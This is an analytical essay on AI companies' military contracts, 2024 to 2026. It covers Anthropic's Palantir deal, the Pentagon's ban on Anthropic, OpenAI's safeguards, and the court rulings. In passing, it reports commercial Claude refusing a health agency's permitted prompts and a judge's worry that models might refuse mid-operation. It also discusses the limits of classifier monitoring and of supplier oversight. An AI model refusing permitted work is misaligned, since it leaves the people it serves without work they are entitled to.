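The Pentagon had plenty of AI suppliers. It had 83 active contracts for generative AI in October 2024, worth between $4 million and $60 million each, Fortune reported, and it could get OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Palantir had already taken over work that Google gave up. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. In an online argument about Anthropic's deal with Palantir, one commenter thought the deal's opponents were imagining a government without language models. The commenter thought the government would more likely train its own on the computers of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic surveillance.

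If the military will get AI either way, it follows only that refusing is futile. To show that supplying it is *good*, the companies must also show that their replacement would be worse. This is the strongest form of their argument, and it is a serious one. A less careful supplier might sell a model that makes more mistakes, or set no limits on its use. In that case, a company that refuses avoids taking part but leaves everyone else slightly worse off.

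A company that refused would probably not be replaced so quickly or completely. Tao Lin, a commenter who thought the Palantir deal was probably good, still disagreed that keeping the government away from AI was hopeless. Lin argued that military projects often stall in bureaucracy, and that an old-fashioned contractor with an exclusive deal might hold up military AI for two years or more. Later events partly support this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. More than a year after the Palantir announcement, Scientific American reported that OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's own tools were still not running there, though this excludes a separate service that Microsoft had built on GPT-4. When President Trump banned Anthropic from government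 agencies in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, according to Fortune (2026). Rivals might have moved faster if Claude had not already been there, so their lag overstates the delay a refusal would have caused. Still, a refusal in 2024 would plausibly have delayed the Pentagon by some months, perhaps a year.

Another commenter preferred that the NSA build its own models, because the agency would not sell them to countries like Saudi Arabia and could stop its staff from taking what they had learned to companies.

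The more basic objection is that this reasoning excuses almost anything. Any arms dealer can say that the customer would otherwise go elsewhere, and if every dealer acts on that, they all make sales that each might have preferred nobody made. Tegmark later described a camp of AI safety people who reason the same way about AI far beyond human ability, arguing that somebody is bound to build it, so it had better be them. The companies themselves didn't follow the argument to its conclusion. If a rival would gladly help design missiles, Anthropic's ban on weapons design is as futile as a ban on intelligence work would have been. Anthropic kept the weapons ban anyway, so it must have had some other reason for drawing the line there.

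So the argument is persuasive only where a replacement is readily available and would come on worse terms. For intelligence analysis in 2024, a replacement was probably fairly easy to find. It is hard to say whether its terms would have been worse, because outsiders could not read any of these companies' contracts.

### Influence from the inside

In November 2024, Evan Hubinger posted the best-known defense of the Palantir deal from inside Anthropic in *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate. Hubinger works on Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for mistakes in the company's approach to safety. He disclosed that he worked for Anthropic and had shown it the post beforehand, and said the opinions were his own.

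Hubinger wrote that the US government is an extremely important actor to engage with for anyone worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and that trying to block it from using AI is not a viable strategy. He would want to think very carefully before crossing some lines, but intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" to him. The journalist Ezra Klein had complained of "everything-bagel liberalism", in which people add so many worthy goals to a project that it fails at its main one. Hubinger feared an "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", in which preventing a catastrophe is never enough and a company must also prevent every way a government could misuse its models.

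This is a sensible point about priorities. A company can ask only so much of a government, and if it uses up its goodwill on minor misuse, it may have none left for dangers that could kill millions. But it is hard to decide which misuse is minor. Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and named surveillance as one of the autocrat's main tools. On that view, some government misuse is itself a catastrophe, so preventing it is essential.

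Hubinger did not explain how engagement turns into influence, but OpenAI has said somewhat more. In 2024 it wanted to help set norms for using AI in national security. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI official who had worked for the Army and on President Obama's National Security Council, told a conference in June 2025 that developing AI safely requires working with the government, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI described a mechanism in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, from July 2026, saying that when it negotiates contracts and works with agencies day to day, it can teach officials what its models do badly and which jobs they are not ready for. That is believable, since the maker usually knows a model's weaknesses before the customer does. One of the LessWrong commenters mentioned that Anthropic would also get practice running its models in high-security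 environments, a benefit that requires no persuasion.

Influence of this kind works through advice, but a company that wants to *refuse* something needs leverage, which exposes a conflict within the defense. If the Pentagon can easily buy elsewhere, threatening to leave gives a supplier little leverage. If the supplier is hard to replace, it has leverage, but refusing to sell would then have kept AI out of the military for a while after all. The companies can avoid this conflict only by taking a middle position, that losing a supplier would inconvenience the Pentagon for some months. The delays in replacing Claude suggest that this is roughly right, but it supports a much more modest claim about influence.

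Hubinger's critics also questioned his motives. Stephen Fowler called his explanation "overly convenient" because it allowed Hubinger to keep his job. Fowler asked how long Hubinger had spent studying the effects of American intelligence work, and what would change his mind. He posed a hypothetical in which Claude sifted social media and phone data to help the United States find union activists and their families. The United States would then pass the list to a friendly dictator, who would torture and kill tens of thousands of them. Ben Pace, himself a harsh critic of Anthropic's leadership, thought it mildly unhelpful to demand so much of an employee who was at least willing to discuss the matter publicly. Fowler later conceded that his opening had been too confrontational but kept his questions.

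Hubinger's argument could be correct even though it was convenient, and at least one regular critic of Anthropic with no job to protect agreed with it. But the example of the activists is a good one, because compiling such a list might well pass for foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic's exception allowed.

### Defensive uses and elected governments

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2024 that their work for the government was limited and mostly protective. OpenAI said its policy and national-security teams formally reviewed each proposed use. It suggested its models might next help with translation, logistics and the study of civilian harm. Anthropic wrote in June about helping "elected governments" serve their constituents.

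On LessWrong, a commenter objected that nothing in the Palantir announcement limited Claude to analysis. An Anthropic employee replied, after checking internally, that the June terms still applied, and pointed to a support page that listed domestic surveillance among the uses still forbidden. This partly settles what the press release left unclear, though it rests on one employee's word. The commenter was unconvinced, because American agencies had run an anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines, using Facebook despite its rules against disinformation. Anthropic had also introduced foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example", which left room for other exceptions. The commenter wanted Anthropic to publish every exception and have a few of its staff check how agencies used Claude. Both requests were reasonable and would have made the defense considerably stronger.

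By 2026, the companies no longer relied on the word "defensive" to justify their military work. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 principles that it should not draw the line between offense and defense, because the same capability can serve either, depending on its purpose and context. It no longer rules out work related to targeting, although it promises to examine such work more closely. Amodei, in his 2026 statement, listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses and called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". OpenAI is right that the line between offense and defense is blurry, but its leaders had drawn that line in December 2024 to reassure employees.

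The appeal to elected government has held up better. There is something odd about an unelected private company overruling an elected government. OpenAI now says that decisions about the use of force belong to governments, as long as they answer to their publics and act within the rule of law. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

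Voters can punish only what they or their representatives find out about, and much of this work is secret. OpenAI has acknowledged that traditional oversight becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams with "paper-era methods" have to review systems working at machine speed. The law can also lag behind the technology. Amodei points out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Such records used to be too scattered to be of much use, but an elected government could now legally use AI to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and few people would know.

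### Meta's case for an American standard

Clegg argued that as open models improve and spread, the world will probably adopt one as a standard, as it did with the operating systems Linux and Android. He said this would happen with or without the United States. Because the standard would then be used in infrastructure, manufacturing and finance around the world, he argued, Americans should want it to be theirs. He wrote that China and others were investing heavily to set the standard first.

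The argument is plausible but only loosely connected to defense work. Lockheed Martin's use of Llama to write code will not lead a factory in Brazil to choose it. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) offered a more practical explanation. Meta was fighting over what counts as open source, since the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, had just published a definition that excluded Llama because Meta withholds its training data and restricts how people may use the model. Meta also had reason to fear that Congress would put export controls on open models, and a model that the American military depends on is harder to portray as helping China.

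Chinese researchers had already adapted Meta's Llama 2 model for military use. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang (2024), describes a chatbot called ChatBIT, which was based on Llama 2 and adapted with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some of its six makers came from institutes under the Chinese army's leading research body. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies. A third paper concerned police work.

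The damage was probably small. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not define what they had measured. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and outsiders did not know whether it was in service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that a model trained on so little data could achieve much. Meta called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized" and said one outdated model was "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies were. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar".

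ChatBIT damages Clegg's argument more than it damages American security. If the whole world builds on an American standard, the Chinese army will too, so ChatBIT is a small example of his plan working. An open standard may bring the United States commercial and political influence, but it cannot give the American military an advantage over rivals who use the same standard. Amodei's strategy instead depends on keeping key resources away from adversaries. He was writing about chips, but giving away finished models fits poorly with the same aim. Both men invoked American leadership against China, but a government could not fully follow both strategies.

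### If the customer rejects the limits

All three companies spoke of responsible use, but their arguments for the partnerships depend on it to very different degrees. Meta's argument would still hold if the Pentagon told a supplier to drop its restrictions or lose the contract, as it later told Anthropic. That argument rests on the spread of American software, and Meta had published no limits for its approved users and could not have enforced any.

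OpenAI's case would mostly hold as well, because it leaves the hardest decisions to elected governments. The company wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". That position makes it harder for OpenAI to justify its own restrictions, which include a contractual ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance. It has also asked Congress to legislate on the same subjects.

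If the military rejected Anthropic's main conditions, the company's reasons for working with it would support different responses. The argument that others would supply the military anyway supports giving in, since a rival will accept the terms. The hope of influence gives some support to staying, but a customer that has just rejected those conditions is unlikely to be influenced. Amodei's argument about democracy supports refusing, because a company that helps the military in order to protect democratic government has no reason to help with uses that would undermine it. In a February 2026 statement, he relied on that argument to refuse mass domestic surveillance, but he refused fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He also offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider, so he evidently believed that somebody else would do the work but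 this time did not treat that as a reason for Anthropic to do it.

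## Whether the companies' limits on military use held

By early 2026, most of the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI had described in 2024 no longer applied or were open to negotiation. Both companies still refused to let their models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic would not drop those two limits, the Pentagon banned the company and replaced its models in about seven months. OpenAI says it negotiated the same limits, but the government has kept secret the parts of the contract that would show how they work.

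### Wider permissions in 2025

Anthropic's exceptions began in 2024 with foreign intelligence analysis. In June 2025 it announced its Claude Gov models for national-security customers. The Pentagon had been using them through Anthropic's partners since March, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it would still forbid "malicious" cyber operations. Few readers of the 2024 terms would have expected "malicious" to exclude lawful military operations, though Anthropic might argue that it does.

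Even after a company changed its policy, its model could refuse requests that the contract allowed. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted every restriction removed. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but refused to give up two, so its 2024 bans on weapons design, disinformation and censorship were apparently negotiable.

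In July 2025 the Pentagon had also signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years. The public learned little about them until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had sued to obtain. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats, and they would use what they learned to refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

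Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies had announced red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing up to build autonomous systems, which she thought cast some doubt on the limits. But "autonomous systems" could also mean a supply drone or a program that repairs computer networks, and the government blacked out the descriptions of what the companies later agreed to deliver.

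The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied that the company ever agreed to the clause, saying that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it and the final contract leaves it out.

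A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, hours later told The Intercept to disregard that, and days later said it was not the final version. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. OpenAI's denial is believable, but it can be true only if the two sides signed a different text under the same label or the agency released the wrong file.

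The clause would not prove much by itself either. It could reflect a practical need, since an analyst translating a terrorist group's threats needs a model that will process violent language. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Which reading is closer depends on what kinds of request the Pentagon had in mind, and the clause does not list any. The unredacted section would show what OpenAI finally accepted. For Anthropic, comparing the successive usage policies for Pentagon work would show which bans it dropped and when.

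### Nobody outside could check

Even a strict limit does little if the supplier cannot tell whether its customer is obeying it. In 2024, a commenter on LessWrong asked Anthropic to have some of its staff check how agencies used Claude. The California court has since found that Anthropic had no way to do this, at least for Claude Gov.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the software is much weaker. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

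According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign in the war with Iran, including to identify targets. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Helping people choose targets may well have been within Anthropic's terms, which ruled out only weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. But if Amodei did not know whether Claude had contributed to the strike, he could hardly have known whether a person made the decision.

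An auditor with a security clearance and independent of both sides could check the stored prompts and risk scores against the two restrictions. Without such an audit, the lack of any known breach is weak evidence that the Pentagon complied.

### The Pentagon demands all lawful purposes

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The reasons of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were the ones he gave in public: today's models are unreliable, and surveillance law has gaps. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March.

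Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in the California ruling, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

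Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump announced the government-wide ban, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

Apart from the insults that came with it, the Pentagon's argument starts from a point that OpenAI and Amodei both accept, that military decisions belong to the government. If a supplier can forbid something the law allows, the argument goes, then a private company is making military policy, and the next supplier might have much worse judgment. Hegseth described this as refusing to give "unelected tech executives" a veto. Thayer (2026) argued more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America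 First Policy Institute, that commanders face uncertainty when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the alternative was a flat prohibition, so Anthropic was offering the Pentagon more room, even if the offer was impractical. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

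The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic accepted and offered to help with, but it is a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for civilian work. Following it would also give the Pentagon's lawyers a great deal of power, because under an all-lawful-purposes contract they would usually be the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. If the aim is democratic control, Congress could write the two limits into law, and the supplier would not need to insist on them.

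### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic was banned. Its contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, and adds some restrictions. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic plus a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

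The February wording is weaker than that description. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the restriction might weaken too. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. However, the passages it has published give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the general phrase "applicable law".

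OpenAI improved the surveillance terms within days. An amendment announced on 2 March prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data, the legal gap Amodei had complained about. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The amendment bans only "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

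OpenAI relies more on controlling the system than on the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates. These include classifiers, programs that scan a model's use for signs of forbidden activity. OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government use the models. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

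That is an advantage over Claude Gov if it works as described. But a classifier can detect a request to guide a weapon more easily than it can identify the purpose of a request. A request to match names against travel records looks much the same whether the people on the list are foreign spies or American protesters, and the prompt may not include the facts that distinguish them. The February contract has a section called "System Oversight" that might explain what OpenAI's staff can see and do, but the government redacted all of it.

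OpenAI's arrangement also makes the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic harder to understand. The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could not do that with Claude Gov, but OpenAI says it runs and updates the safeguards around its models while the military uses them.

Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Amodei was harsher, calling the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information published. Hvylya had reported that nearly 100 OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's red lines, and on 6 March protesters displayed killer robots outside the Capitol. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their support for a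 direct competitor against one of their employers' customers suggests that they did not think OpenAI's deal had settled the matter.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. Both cases were about whether the government could penalize Anthropic for its position. Anthropic did not ask either court to make the Pentagon keep using Claude on the company's terms.

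In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The government relied on a four-page memo in which Michael said Claude might contain "backdoors" and complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining rationale was distrust of Anthropic, and Lin concluded that it had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She cited Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defense.

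The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, holding by two votes to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had stressed that such models are unpredictable, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at that hearing, dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet.

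Katsas's worry holds even without a backdoor, because a model's training might lead it to refuse an order in the middle of an operation, as the commercial Claude had refused the health agency's prompts. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, and every AI company trains its models to refuse some things. The danger is therefore not specific to Anthropic, and is a reason to test all suppliers' models thoroughly.

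The two rulings are compatible. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order cutting contractors off from Anthropic, while the appeals court let the Pentagon keep the company out of its own supply chain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. If so, a supplier can still ask for limits but now risks much more than losing the sale.

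Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

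### What taking part achieved

The companies had hoped that working with the government would give them some say in how it used AI. Anthropic had the best chance of this because it had been first onto classified networks, had passed an 18-month security review, and by its own undisputed account had received only praise for Claude's performance. When Anthropic used its position to refuse something, the Pentagon began to replace the company.

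Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that work on Maven, the military's system for analyzing intelligence and targets, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reported that the BBC had learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

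Michael and Sankar both had reason to make the switch sound easy. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, though the complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents. The schedule is better evidence of how hard the switch was. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days and overran by a few weeks, so Anthropic's departure was inconvenient but manageable. Michael also called relying on a single model a mistake, and with several suppliers the Pentagon will find the next refusal easier to handle.

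OpenAI's experience gives more support to the theory of influence. If OpenAI's account is true, the Pentagon asked for a "minimal refusal rates" clause and removed it when the company refused. The March amendment was another concession. OpenAI also joined a planned Pentagon working group with other AI companies, and the 2025 contracts already had suppliers advising on AI strategy, forecasting risks and, in Google's case, teaching seminars on responsible AI. Khlaaf objected, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

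Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get those terms. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier over surveillance and was under public pressure on the same subject, so it had good reason to give the next one clearer language. This is a guess from the timing, and OpenAI describes the amendment as a clarification of what both sides already intended. OpenAI had less success on matters beyond its own contract. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, but the Pentagon designated it one within days. OpenAI had also asked that the same terms be available to every AI company. The papers released so far for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

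Anthropic kept some influence in Washington after the ban, apparently because the government wanted the capabilities of its Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and Amodei held talks at the White House about working together. News reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Anthropic would have had Mythos to offer even if it had not signed the 2024 deals.

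One could test whether the companies' participation changed anything by comparing the Pentagon's first drafts with the contracts that OpenAI, Google and xAI signed, and looking for military uses that officials dropped after a company objected. OpenAI says the government has already released one such draft by mistake.
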